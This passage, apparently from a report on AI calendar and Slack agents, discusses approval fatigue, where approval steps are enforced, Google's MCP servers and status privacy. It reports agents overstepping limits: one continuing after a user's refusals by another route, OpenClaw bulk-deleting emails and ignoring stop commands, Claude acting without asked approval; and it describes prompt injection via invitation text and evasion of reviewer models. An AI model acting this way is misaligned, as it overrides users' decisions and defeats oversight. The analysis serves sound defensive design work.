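One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Similarly, if the product manager refuses to let a calendar agent decline the budget meeting, the agent might create a focus-time event that makes Google Calendar decline it for her. The agent should treat her refusal as applying to the result as well as the method.

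### Approval fatigue

People who receive many permission requests tend to start approving them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Even diligent people can do this, because when nearly every request is harmless, reading one takes time and almost never changes the answer. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, a hundred separate interruptions take about 13 minutes. After forty harmless requests, a user has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and approves it because it looks familiar.

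Unclear requests make people worse at granting and withholding permission, because reading them tells the user little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted without approval for each action, sometimes because users wanted to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission mechanisms, also warns that repeated requests encourage people to grant too much.

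The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. Its usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), tracked how people's habits change with experience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* introduced an automated reviewer that decides on most actions in the user's place, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared that reviewer with people.

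| What Anthropic measured | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that users approve | 93%, later 97% | Ordinary use of Claude Code |
| Plans that users reject | 39% | Ordinary use of Claude Code |
| Sessions that start with requests turned off | 25% | Interactive use, mid-2026 |
| Users who have ever turned requests off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Ordinary use, mid-2026 |
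| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions | Interactive use, late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Dangerous commands that people catch | 13.6% | 1,053 paid testers in a test environment |
| Dangerous commands that people catch after 50 or more requests | About 5% | The same testers |

The 97 percent approval rate could reflect perfect judgment, if the 3 percent of requests that users refused were exactly the bad ones. Anthropic's test with paid testers is more informative because it had a known right answer. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. The clearest measurement of approval fatigue so far is the decline in the share of such commands that testers caught, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty requests.

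However, the testers were working in someone else's test environment and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong, so people protecting their own files might do better. The automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the comparison because it was about to make the reviewer the default. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17 percent, and Anthropic acknowledged that replacing a careful human reviewer with it would arguably be a step backwards.

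Users who turn off permission requests may still monitor the agent. Anthropic found that newer users interrupted Claude Code in about 5 percent of turns and more experienced users in about 9 percent. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. That works for a programmer who has the agent's output on her screen, but a standing instruction to update a Slack status or calendar applies mostly while the user is in a meeting or asleep, and so unlikely to be watching.

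### From code to calendars

The percentages from coding shouldn't be applied directly to office calendars, because a programmer can receive fifty requests in an afternoon. If the product manager's agent asked her about five invitations a day, fifty requests would take two working weeks. Her attention might recover overnight, or it might decline just as far over a longer period. Anthropic's experiment measured single sessions, so it doesn't show which would happen.

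Calendar requests are also easier to understand than shell commands, which can puzzle even an expert. "Decline Thursday's budget meeting?" needs no technical knowledge. This should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Yan described every action in plain language, and people asked to approve each action still allowed 40 percent of the overreach.

Programmers have better protection when they approve something bad. Many run their agents in a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes can't spread, and can restore earlier versions of their files. The product manager can't take back an apology that has already reached the meeting's organiser, so she has more reason than a programmer to read each request.

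Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who leaves all his own coding to the automated reviewer but checks each item himself when the agent reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. One engineer in a vendor's promotional article is weak evidence, but his distinction between his own work and actions that involve other people is sensible. By that standard, a user would need to check almost every reply the agent sends to an invitation.

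The factors that programmers weigh probably apply to office workers better than the rates do. Office workers can also ask how much harm a change could do, whether they expected it and whether it fits what they asked for. But programmers' limits would rule out many calendar agents. Most of those surveyed would never give an agent access to their email or personal information, and an agent that can see neither will struggle to judge whether an invitation matters.

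### What people want an assistant to do unasked

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults with some experience of AI. Each considered nine tasks from different areas of life and said how much of each task an AI system should do, from none of it to "the entire amount". For communication, 25.3 percent of respondents wanted AI to do everything, the largest share for any area. Across all areas, 15 percent of answers were for full automation and 16 percent were for none.

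Respondents who wanted at least some help with scheduling appointments described how the AI should provide it, and 76.8 percent of their descriptions had the AI carry out the task or produce the result itself. But users can delegate this work and still make the final decision. One respondent wanted the AI to find and coordinate times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

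Only 8.8 percent of the descriptions explicitly included a right for the respondent to review, choose or overrule. The other respondents wouldn't necessarily give up that right, since the question was about how the AI should do the task, and some may have taken their final say for granted.

Wheeler and colleagues found that trust in the agent was closely linked to how much people wanted to delegate. With other factors held equal, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with a desire for about half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for the same task also wanted more automation. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after adjusting for the other factors. The respondents liked AI more than most people do, and 61.9 percent had a positive attitude towards it.

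Wheeler and colleagues asked about tasks that a user hands over, while the overreach in Yan's experiment involved actions the user had never requested, so the answers are compatible. A person can want an agent to handle all her scheduling and still object when it announces her travels. In Yan's experiment, 31 of the 35 rule writers chose "Ask me first" for sending or publishing information. People seem happy for an agent to do the work, but most want it to check with them before telling others something on their behalf.

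Better survey questions would help here. The questionnaire in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) asks whether an agent should propose a 15-minute study session in a free evening and wait, or add it and then tell the user. Office workers could answer the same question about adding a focus block, changing a status and declining a meeting. Their colleagues should answer too. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) assigned people to consider automatically shared information as its sender, subject or recipient. If an agent sets a product manager's status to "Lunch with Priya", it shares information about Priya without asking her.

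### Fewer requests or better ones

This evidence may mean that approval steps protect people very little, so products should use few of them. Yan's participants approved a good deal of overreach even though the requests were easy to understand, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Designers can remove many approval requests without removing all protection. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84 percent fewer requests in Claude Code when a sandbox automatically approved actions within its limits.

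Users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests, which suggests that they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes.

Alternatively, people may approve requests they should refuse because the requests are badly designed. A typical request shows only the next step, which may look harmless. Suppose a product manager has told her agent to keep medical matters private. The agent copies a medical appointment from her personal calendar into a draft status, then asks, "Update your Slack status?" She has approved dozens of status changes and clicks "Yes". A better request would quote her instruction, show the exact status text, and include a note that the text came from her personal calendar and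 will be visible to her colleagues.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to permission requests. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and half of the requests were for actions that broke the user's instructions. People approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe actions when the request was short and conventional, 43.3 percent when it showed the exact details of the action, and 32.5 percent when it also included the user's instructions and a full history. Approval fell to 24.2 percent when the same facts were organized around the consequence of the action.

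Most of this improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from the last step, from a full history to a statement of the consequence, could have been due to chance, since each version had only 20 participants. The median time to answer rose from 16.3 seconds for the conventional request to 33.2 seconds for the one about consequences. People also refused more safe requests, 14.2 percent instead of 8.3 percent.

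Those extra refusals matter a great deal when bad requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, the user would not want ten of the changes, and she answers as Hossain's volunteers did:

| | Conventional request | Request that states the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted changes she approves | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Wanted changes she refuses | 83 | 140 |
| Time spent answering | About 4.5 hours | About 9.2 hours |

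The better request prevents about three unwanted changes but also 58 that she wanted, so it is worthwhile only if an unwanted change does at least 19 times as much harm as the absence of a wanted one. With the illustrative figures used earlier for deciding when to ask, this ratio is 20 for declining a meeting, so the better request is barely worthwhile even before counting the time she spends reading it. The ratio is 200 for a status that reveals a medical appointment, which clearly justifies the better request, but only 2 for an emoji, which is far too low. These results are rough because people who see bad requests half the time are probably more suspicious than people who see one in a hundred.

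If people stop reading permission requests, a well-designed request will do no better than a short one after the fiftieth repetition. If poor design is the main problem, people will keep catching mistakes when the requests are well designed. The existing studies don't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic's testers answered long series of requests but saw only commands, while Hossain's volunteers saw well-designed requests but answered only twelve.

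A decisive experiment would give office workers a real calendar agent for several months and randomly vary the number and design of its permission requests. The researchers would occasionally insert a request for a change the worker wouldn't want, such as declining a meeting with an important client, and prevent the agent from carrying it out. They would count how many of these requests each worker caught and how many useful changes each worker refused. A second group would have no approval step, only notices and an undo button. If that group caught as many mistakes in time, the approval step would not be worth the interruptions, however well designed it was.

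Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence better supports asking users rarely than asking about everything in more detail. Designers should save the longer, clearer requests for declining meetings and for setting statuses that might reveal something private.

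## Where the approval step is enforced

A clear question protects the product manager only if some part of the software makes sure she sees it. Suppose she tells her agent, "Ask me before you decline a meeting," and its model then chooses to decline Thursday's budget meeting because it clashes with her contract review. Four parts of the system can stop the refusal before it reaches the organiser: the model can follow her instruction and ask first, a second model can review the proposed refusal, the application that runs the agent can hold the request, or the calendar service that receives the request can hold it.

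The survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* classifies agent systems by what enforces the permission rule. Two researchers at the University of Washington reviewed 20 papers and one open-source project from 2024 to 2026, then tried five commercial agents. At one end of their classification, only the model's own best effort enforces the rule. Other systems use a second model, ordinary program code or the user's decision at each step, and some leave enforcement to a third party, such as the company that provides the tool.

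The survey distinguishes deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer for the same facts, from a model's judgment, which can differ between two readings of the same invitation. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules deterministically. That count includes any system that always stops and asks the user, because no model decides whether to ask.

### A rule in the agent's instructions

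The simplest way to require approval is to write the rule into the text the model reads before it acts. When the budget invitation arrives, the model should ask the product manager and wait for an answer, but nothing outside the model checks that it does.

If the model fails to follow the rule to ask first, it calls its tool for answering invitations, and Google Calendar declines the meeting because the agent's token is valid. The same thing happens if the model misreads an earlier message as approval. For example, the user may have written that morning, "Keep Thursday afternoon clear for the contracts," and the model may treat this as approval to decline the meeting.

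A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long task fills the window, many agents replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may leave out a rule from the start of the conversation.

Summer Yue, who directed alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a case on X in February 2026. She used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she confirmed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and by her account its size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

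The explanation is Yue's own, and one inbox is too little evidence to tell how often this happens. But the case shows how a trial can mislead a careful user. The agent asked for approval throughout the test, which never filled the context window. A calendar agent could likewise ask for approval during a month of ordinary invitations, then lose that rule when a request to tidy up a year of recurring meetings fills its context window.

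A developer can make forgetting less likely by storing the rule outside the conversation and reinserting it before every action. This would probably have helped Yue, but it doesn't prevent misreading, since a model with the rule in its context can still act as if the user has already agreed.

Written instructions are still worth having because they can express almost anything, including conditions that no calendar has a field for, such as "Ask me if the organiser has already moved the meeting for my sake."

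### A second model that reviews each action

A company can put another model between the agent and its tools. Google offers one version of this, semantic governance policies, as a preview on its Gemini platform for businesses. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a judge model checks each proposed tool call before it runs. The judge compares the call with the user's request and with rules that the company's legal or compliance staff have written in plain language. If the call fails either check, the agent receives a denial message and the tool does not run.

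Suppose the product manager's agent fails to apply her rule, "Ask me before you decline a meeting," and proposes to decline the budget meeting. The judge checks the conversation, finds the rule but no approval from her, and blocks the action. If the agent had misread her message about keeping Thursday clear, the judge might catch the error or make the same one.

The judge can also miss a rule for the same reason the agent does. According to Google, the judge bases its decision on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the company's policies. If compaction has removed the rule from the conversation and nobody has written it elsewhere, the judge may have nothing to enforce. The company could add a policy that no agent may decline a meeting without the user's agreement. But compliance staff write the policies, so an employee's personal rule depends on text the agent may already have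 lost.

Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. Google advises companies to watch the verdicts in a trial mode before using them to block anything, and to keep their other controls. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which the agent's model sends piece by piece as it writes them.

Even an imperfect reviewer can prevent many mistakes. Suppose an agent tries to decline a meeting without asking in one out of every 100 calendar clashes, and the reviewer misses 11 percent of those attempts, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did with dangerous commands. The agent would then decline without approval in about one clash in 900. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because an ambiguous message can mislead both.

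A reviewer that only blocks actions also doesn't provide an approval step. The product manager wanted the agent to ask her, but the denial message goes only to the agent. A good agent would then ask her, but another might look for a different way to clear her afternoon.

### A check in the application

A model can't change a calendar by itself. It writes a request to use a tool, and the application running the agent passes the request to the calendar service. The application can therefore hold any request until the user answers, using ordinary code that doesn't consult the model. A simplified set of rules might look like this:

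```
Tool only reads the calendar                          -> run it
Tool answers an invitation, and the answer is "no"    -> ask the user
Tool creates an event that declines other invitations -> ask the user
Anything else                                         -> ask the user
```

When the product manager's agent tries to decline the budget meeting, the second line applies and a question appears on her screen. The application enforces her rule, so the question appears even if the rule is no longer in the model's context. Her message about Thursday afternoon doesn't change this, because the code checks only which tool is being called and her answer to the question.

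The code is reliable only for the cases its developer thought of. Without the third and last lines, an agent could create a focus-time event and let Google Calendar decline the meeting for her. The last line covers whatever the developer overlooked, such as deleting a meeting she organises, which cancels it for everyone. It also makes the agent ask more questions, some about harmless changes, and people who see too many questions stop reading them.

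If the model writes its own approval request, it can present a misreading to the user as fact. For example, the user might see "Decline duplicate invitation?" when the two meetings only have similar names. The application should take the title, organiser and time from the calendar and use the model's explanation only as an addition.

An application can enforce rules only on requests that pass through it. If the product manager connects her calendar to two assistants and blocks one from declining meetings, the other can still decline them. An agent that operates a web browser can also open her calendar and click "No" on an invitation without using any calendar tool.

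### What testers found in commercial agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* tested five agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode, and OpenAI's Codex.

Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected. The researchers found in their browser's technical log that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They think a model sometimes reviews the request in the user's place without telling the user. The only way they found to switch this off was to take the tool away from Claude.

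A draft does little harm because nobody else sees it until someone sends it. The researchers don't report a test in which Claude declined a meeting under the same setting, and Claude's software may treat replies to other people more strictly. But a user who selects "Needs approval" can reasonably expect to be asked every time, and that expectation would have been wrong for drafts.

ChatGPT was stricter in chat mode, where it requested approval for every action that needed permission. The researchers could not turn these requests off or approve actions in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT controlled a remote browser, and the researchers could not set any permissions for it. It took actions without asking, such as opening Gmail, that would have needed approval in chat mode. A user who learned from chat mode that ChatGPT always asks would wrongly expect it to do the same in agent mode.

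Codex had a visible switch for review by a model, which was off by default. When on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not have the model approve calendar searches while she approved any refusals of invitations herself.

The researchers observed these products from outside because the companies don't publish the code, and all five may have changed since. This comparison relies on the companies' own descriptions for Slackbot and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which is unrelated to Claude Cowork.

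| Product | How approval works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | The user chooses a setting for each permission, but "Needs approval" did not always produce a question | Researchers' test |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user approves every action that needs permission | Researchers' test |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | The user can't set permissions for the remote browser | Researchers' test |
| Codex | The user approves actions or lets a model review all of them | Researchers' test |
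| Copilot Cowork | The user approves each action | Microsoft's description |
| Slackbot | The user approves status changes and new events, and chooses how much to delegate in tasks that start by themselves | Slack's description |

Microsoft and Slack say that the user will be asked, but their descriptions don't explain which part of the software guarantees it. "The user approves each action" would also be true of an agent whose developer had only instructed it to ask, until it failed to ask. A company could clarify this by stating that ordinary code holds each change until the user approves it, and by listing the changes this covers.

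### A check in the calendar service

The calendar service is the last place that can stop the refusal. It can hold a change until the user confirms it, whatever happened earlier. MCP has a feature for this called elicitation, and Google has a guide for developers titled *Handle user approvals with form elicitation*. In general, elicitation works like this:

1. The agent asks the MCP server to decline the budget meeting.
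2. The server doesn't decline it yet. It sends the application a short form for the user.
3. The application shows the form, and the user accepts, refuses or closes it.
4. The server declines the meeting only if she accepted.

The server sends the form even if the model fails to apply the rule or applies it incorrectly, and even if the application's developer never wrote an approval check. The server's check covers every agent that reaches her calendar through that server, so she doesn't have to set up the same protection in each assistant.

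The form still passes through the application. A badly built application might let the model fill it in, and the server would receive an acceptance that the product manager never gave. MCP lets a server send her to a web page instead, where she answers the service directly. That takes her longer, so it makes more sense for turning down a client than for adding a lunch break.

Unlike the other parts of the chain, a calendar service can directly determine what a change will do. It can show the user that a new focus-time event would decline three meetings, one of them with a client. An application could work this out only by reading the calendar and copying Google's rules for declining meetings.

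A service that enforces the approval step has little information about what its user wants. Unless it lets her enter her own rules, it has to treat everyone alike, and she will have to answer questions about meetings she would happily let the agent decline. A service may also have no approval step. When an agent calls Slack's users.profile.set method with a valid token, Slack changes the status at once, so any request to approve the wording has to come from the agent or its application.

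### Google's managed tools

Google moved part of the approval step into its own services on 24 November 2026, when it released MCP servers for eight Workspace products, including Gmail, Drive and Calendar. It also released a command-line tool for agents that run on a developer's computer. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) lists user confirmations, audit logging and administrator controls among the built-in features.

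According to GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に、Googleがメール送信や共有変更に人の確認を挟む仕組みを一般提供* (2026), a service could once treat a valid token as a sign of the user's own intention. Google's main argument is that this is insufficient when an agent moves between emails, documents and other systems by itself. Google therefore wants to check policies and ask people for confirmation on the path each request takes.

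The new servers check every request against the organisation's permissions, its rules against leaking data and the labels on its documents. An agent can write a draft or summarise a document without asking, but the user has to confirm before the agent sends an email, changes who can open a file in Drive or makes edits in bulk.

None of those three triggers is specific to calendars. The Calendar server can do a good deal, though. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, lists searching, suggesting times, answering invitations, and creating, updating and deleting events. Set against the published triggers, these actions come out as follows:

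| Calendar action | Does a published trigger cover it? |
|---|---|
| Search events or suggest times | No, and it changes nothing |
| Create one event | Not by name |
| Update or delete one event | Not by name |
| Update or delete many events | Possibly, as a bulk edit |
| Accept or decline one invitation | Not by name |

Google may still ask for confirmation in some of these cases. For example, a refusal can reach the organiser as an email, and Google could treat declining a meeting as sending an email. But the product manager shouldn't assume that Google's server will ask for confirmation before her agent declines the budget meeting, so she needs the rule in the application as well.

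Google requires confirmation before an agent sends an email that reads "Sorry, I can't come on Thursday", but an agent can deliver the same message without confirmation by declining the invitation. If confirmation depends on the tool and not on who will receive the result, an agent may bypass it unintentionally, because declining is the more direct way to refuse.

### The rule from 1 February 2027

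Confirmations in a new server protect only users whose agents go through that server. So far, agents have reached Google Calendar through the same programming interface as other software, where a valid request takes effect immediately. From 1 February 2027, Google's terms require a tool to use Google's MCP servers if it "is or is driven by an AI Agent". Smith, who quotes the clause, notes that the terms also forbid developers from disguising an agent to avoid it. Google may restrict or remove access for anyone who breaks the terms.

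Google enforces the rule partly through its contract with developers and only partly through technical barriers. It first relies on developers to declare their agents by checking a box marked "Use this client for an AI-powered agent". After February, agents will still be able to use the older interface, but with lower limits on the number of requests. An agent that ignores the terms could therefore still decline a meeting without asking the user to confirm, at least until Google notices.

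Ordinary software is exempt, so a fixed rule that declines every Friday meeting can keep using the older interface. The boundary is less clear for a small script that sends a week's events to a model and follows its advice. Smith thinks the definitions are broad enough to include it.

Reaction was quick. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports complaints from business customers and developers that the change could complicate the building of agents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the dispute, relays several of them:

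- Peter Liu, a co-founder of the financial software company Compound, has to rebuild the connector that brings customers' Google Calendar data into its product. He believes Google wants everyone on MCP so that it can limit what agents do.
- Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard and uses outside agents for his email, worries that Google's own agents will end up with privileges that others lack.
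- Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that his firm might have to leave Gmail. He called Google's product a "walled garden".

A Google spokesperson said the policy is meant to protect users' data and to protect Google's infrastructure from automated misuse. The company says its own agents follow the same rules and that it is working to close the gap between what the older interface and the new servers can do.

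Liu is right that the change lets Google limit agents, as any approval step in a service does. The better objection is about who sets the limits and whether they apply equally. If Google's own assistant could decline a meeting silently while a competitor's had to ask, users would probably find Google's more convenient, and the confirmation would protect Google's business more than users' calendars. Google has promised equal treatment, and outsiders could check this by giving both agents the same requests and counting how often each has to ask for confirmation.

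The charges are harder to defend as a safety measure, because they don't make an agent ask before it declines a meeting. From April 2027, Google will bill large developers between $0.10 and $0.50 per 1,000 requests. The first 5,000 MCP requests a day are free for each project and app, and Google says that more than 99 percent of active developers with agents stay below the paid level. A small company that checks the calendars of 10,000 customers every fifteen minutes would make 960,000 requests a day, which would cost between $96 and $480 before discounts. The fees may discourage wasteful checking and help pay for the servers.

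Under another term, Google may set a 30-day limit on how long developers keep what it calls technical information, which Smith reports includes memory indexes and user profiles built from Workspace data. The limit protects privacy, but it could also make an agent's judgment worse. The agent needs a long record of confirmed refusals, and few people refuse enough meetings in a month to provide one. If the limit applies to such a record, the agent may have to keep asking for approval longer than its reliability justifies, or judge its user's wishes from very recent evidence.

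The Calendar server also can't create a new calendar, according to Smith. A user who wants to keep an agent out of her main calendar would have to create a separate one herself, which is slightly inconvenient but arguably a useful safeguard.

### Invitations from other people

An agent can mistake text in a calendar invitation for an instruction from its user. Anyone who knows the user's address can usually send an invitation, and the model reads the description in the same stream of text as the user's own rules. If the agent gets wrong who wrote something, it may also get wrong whether the user has approved a change. An approval rule that exists only in that text is therefore weakest when the agent confuses someone else's text with the user's, which is when the user needs the rule.

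The strongest reason to enforce approval outside the model is that the application's code doesn't read the description of the budget meeting, so nothing in the description can make the code skip asking the user for approval. The same is true of a confirmation that the calendar service requires.

A reviewing model is a middle option that can detect when an action is unrelated to what the user wanted. In an example from Google that Pogorelec describes, an agent reads a planning document containing hidden text that tells it to delete a folder of drafts, and the reviewing model blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. The example illustrates how Google says the product should behave and is not a measurement of its performance. According to the University of Washington survey, attackers who adapt to such reviewers can get past them.

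Google's guide *Configure security for MCP servers*, written while the servers were in preview, requires developers to check prompts and responses for malicious content. They can use Google's filter, Model Armor, or another one if they document it so that users can accept the risk. Google warns that a more sensitive setting may produce more false alarms. With a calendar, a false alarm could hide a genuine invitation from the agent and cause the user to miss a meeting.

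No check outside the model can make the user read the approval request. If a stranger's text leads the agent to propose declining a meeting and the product manager approves, she will miss the meeting even though the application and the calendar service both worked correctly.

### Rules that ordinary code can apply

*How Agents Ask for Permission* concludes that users of the five commercial agents usually had to choose between answering constant permission requests and letting an AI-based reviewer decide, and that they couldn't always control the reviewer.

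For calendars, there is often a third option, which is to have ordinary code check the agent's action against a rule. An invitation lists its organiser, start and end times, and guests, and the calendar shows whether the user is free. If the product manager wants the agent to accept her manager David's meetings between 9:00 and 17:30 when she has nothing else in her calendar, the application can check those conditions exactly. It can let matching acceptances through and ask her about the rest, so she gets fewer questions without relying on a model to decide.

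"Decline low-priority meetings" can't work this way, because priority isn't a field. She could replace it with a similar rule, such as declining meetings that have more than twenty guests and nobody from her team. The new rule is cruder and will sometimes be wrong, but she can see in advance which meetings it will affect.

Most people won't want to write conditions. A model could derive them from the product manager's sentence, as in the confirmation screen suggested for Copilot, and code would then apply them. The model should derive them before reading any invitation. The survey's researchers are wary of letting a model write the enforcement code, because it can make mistakes or follow misleading text while writing it. A short list of conditions that the product manager can read reduces that risk, though she may not notice if one is missing.

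Of the 21 research systems in the survey, 12 try to spare users the work of writing rules, and five of those also enforce the rules deterministically. None of those five has a formally defined set of rules, which the researchers would also like, but they believe a system with all three properties is feasible.

The software also has to determine whether an answer applies to later requests. IsolateGPT and GAAP treat a user's answer as a change to her rules and apply it to later requests. This means fewer questions, but if the product manager agrees to miss Thursday's budget meeting, she hasn't necessarily agreed to miss next month's. Two other systems learn from a user's answers without letting her prevent or reverse what they learned. Separate buttons labeled "Decline this meeting only" and "Always decline this meeting" would let her specify which she means.

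A simple test can help show users where their own agent's approval step is enforced. The product manager could send herself an invitation from a private account and tell the agent, "Decline this without asking me." If she is still asked to confirm, the application or the service probably holds refusals for approval, however the model interprets her instruction. If the refusal goes straight through, the software may have treated her prompt as approval, as Claude did with the email draft, and she shouldn't count on being asked when the agent misunderstands her.

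## Colleagues and employers who rely on the signal

Every approval step described so far involves only the product manager, not the organiser of the budget meeting, who reads the refusal and plans the meeting without her. He may drop the item she was due to present, or move a decision to a week when she is on holiday.

One can argue that a user's permission isn't enough for an agent to set her status or reply for her. Colleagues read a status or a reply as her own statement and plan around it, but they never agreed to rely on an agent's guess about her. If that is right, the decision to let the agent speak for her was partly theirs.

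### What colleagues take a status to mean

Many people already expect software to set statuses. Slack's *Sync your status with your calendar* says that users' statuses will update automatically when their next meeting starts. Webex's *Show when you're out of office* describes a status that is based on the automatic replies a user has set in Outlook or Google Calendar. In an office with such tools, a colleague who sees "In a meeting" will probably assume the status came from the calendar.

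When an agent sets the status "Reviewing contracts until 3," a colleague is likely to think the product manager typed it and knew it was true, because it names a task and a time, as a person would. Colleagues will make this mistake more often as agents get better at writing.

A status set by hand can also mislead, as when Slack users left vacation messages up after coming home. An agent that clears every status on time may mislead fewer people than a forgetful user. But colleagues can often spot an outdated status because they have seen the person at work, and they have no such clue when a wrong status is recent and specific. Several tools can also try to set the same status, and Reclaim's *Why is my Slack status not getting set?* warns that another integration may override Reclaim's.

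People plan around some signals more than others, and a declined invitation affects their plans most. A colleague who sees a memo emoji may wait an hour before asking a question. An out-of-office status has more effect than the emoji because Slack shows it to people when they need the user. According to Slack's *Set your out of office status*, anyone who mentions the user in a channel receives a private message with the details, and anyone who writes to her directly sees the status above the message field. They may well take the question to somebody else.

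Colleagues accept Ruth's answers to David's invitations because they know who she is and can ask her whether his refusal is firm. If she gets it wrong, David has to put it right. They never agreed to rely on her, just as they never agreed to rely on an agent's guess, but the organiser of the budget meeting may not know that an agent replied, and the product manager might later excuse herself by blaming it.

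So colleagues can fairly expect her to stand behind what her agent tells them and correct it when it is wrong, but they don't get a veto over how she answers her invitations. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, takes a similar line in its advice to the public, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*. The AEPD mentions calendar management as a typical task for an agent and asks users to consider, before delegating, whether doing so will affect anyone else.

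### A medical appointment or a job interview

Suppose the agent copies the title of a calendar event, "Fertility clinic", into the product manager's status. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain the problem. In her view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. She describes each flow by the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it passes.

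| | Clinic to patient | Agent to colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The agent, under the user's name |
| Recipient | The user | Everyone in the Slack workspace |
| Person concerned | The user | The user |
| Information | An appointment at 14:00 | The same appointment |
| Terms | In confidence | Open to anyone who looks at her profile |

The information and the person it describes are the same in both columns, but the recipients and the terms are different. The user's decision to give the agent access to her calendar and Slack profile therefore doesn't justify the disclosure. She could post the same words herself, because a patient may decide to tell people about her own treatment, but she hasn't made that decision when the agent posts them without asking.

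A job interview is a worse case in one respect. Recruiters and applicants normally keep an application secret from the applicant's current employer, and a status reading "Interview at Northgate Bank" reveals it to that employer.

Copying a calendar event's title into a Slack status is a plausible mistake for an agent. Slack's help page on calendar syncing now mentions only that a default emoji appears when an out-of-office event begins. An older copy of the page, titled *Enterprise Grid에서 부재중 상태 설정* in Korean, also said that the status message would match the event's title.

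A vague status such as "Busy until 3" protects a user's privacy only if the agent uses such wording consistently. If the status usually reads "Budget review until 11" or "Lunch until 2", but reads "Busy until 3" on alternate Thursdays, colleagues will notice the pattern. The agent should choose from a few fixed phrases for every event, unless the user has approved something more specific. The calendar app Reclaim offers a version of this, letting users choose which categories of event change their status and write the message themselves.

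A meeting title can also reveal something about another person. "Final warning, Tom" shows the whole company that Tom may lose his job. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), a summary of the AEPD's advice, states that the user's authorisation does not cover the data of people in her contacts, chats and files. So the product manager can't waive Tom's privacy, even if she is happy to share her own schedule.

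An agent can't learn the norms of a particular office from Nissenbaum's theory. A team of five friends may all post "Dentist" without a thought, while the same word might seem odd in a bank. A model that has learned from many offices could easily misjudge one of them.

### "Busy" when the user can be reached

On another afternoon the product manager is at her desk with no meetings. Her agent marks 13:00 to 15:00 as busy in her calendar and sets her Slack status to "Busy until 3" so she can concentrate.

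The calendar entry is accurate even if she is working alone, because colleagues understand a busy block to mean that they shouldn't book the time. The Slack status is less clear, because a colleague may think it means she won't see a message. At 13:20 a customer's system fails, and a support engineer needs to know whether the contract promises a replacement within a day. She could tell him in two minutes, but he reads the status and waits until 15:00, and so does the customer. She wanted to avoid interruptions, but she would probably have accepted this one.

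The wording makes a great difference:

- "In a meeting until 3" is false.
- "Out of office" is also false, and Slack will send it to anyone who mentions her.
- "Busy until 3" is true in one sense and misleading in another.
- "Focusing until 3, call if urgent" is true and tells the engineer what to do.

People have always told small lies about being busy, and an office where everyone had to account for every quiet hour would be unpleasant. But a person who pretends to be in a meeting usually considers who is asking and answers when the support engineer calls, whereas an agent shows the same status to everyone, every afternoon. If many agents do this, colleagues will learn that "busy" often means "available if you insist" and start interrupting people who really are with a client.

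### An automatic refusal to a client

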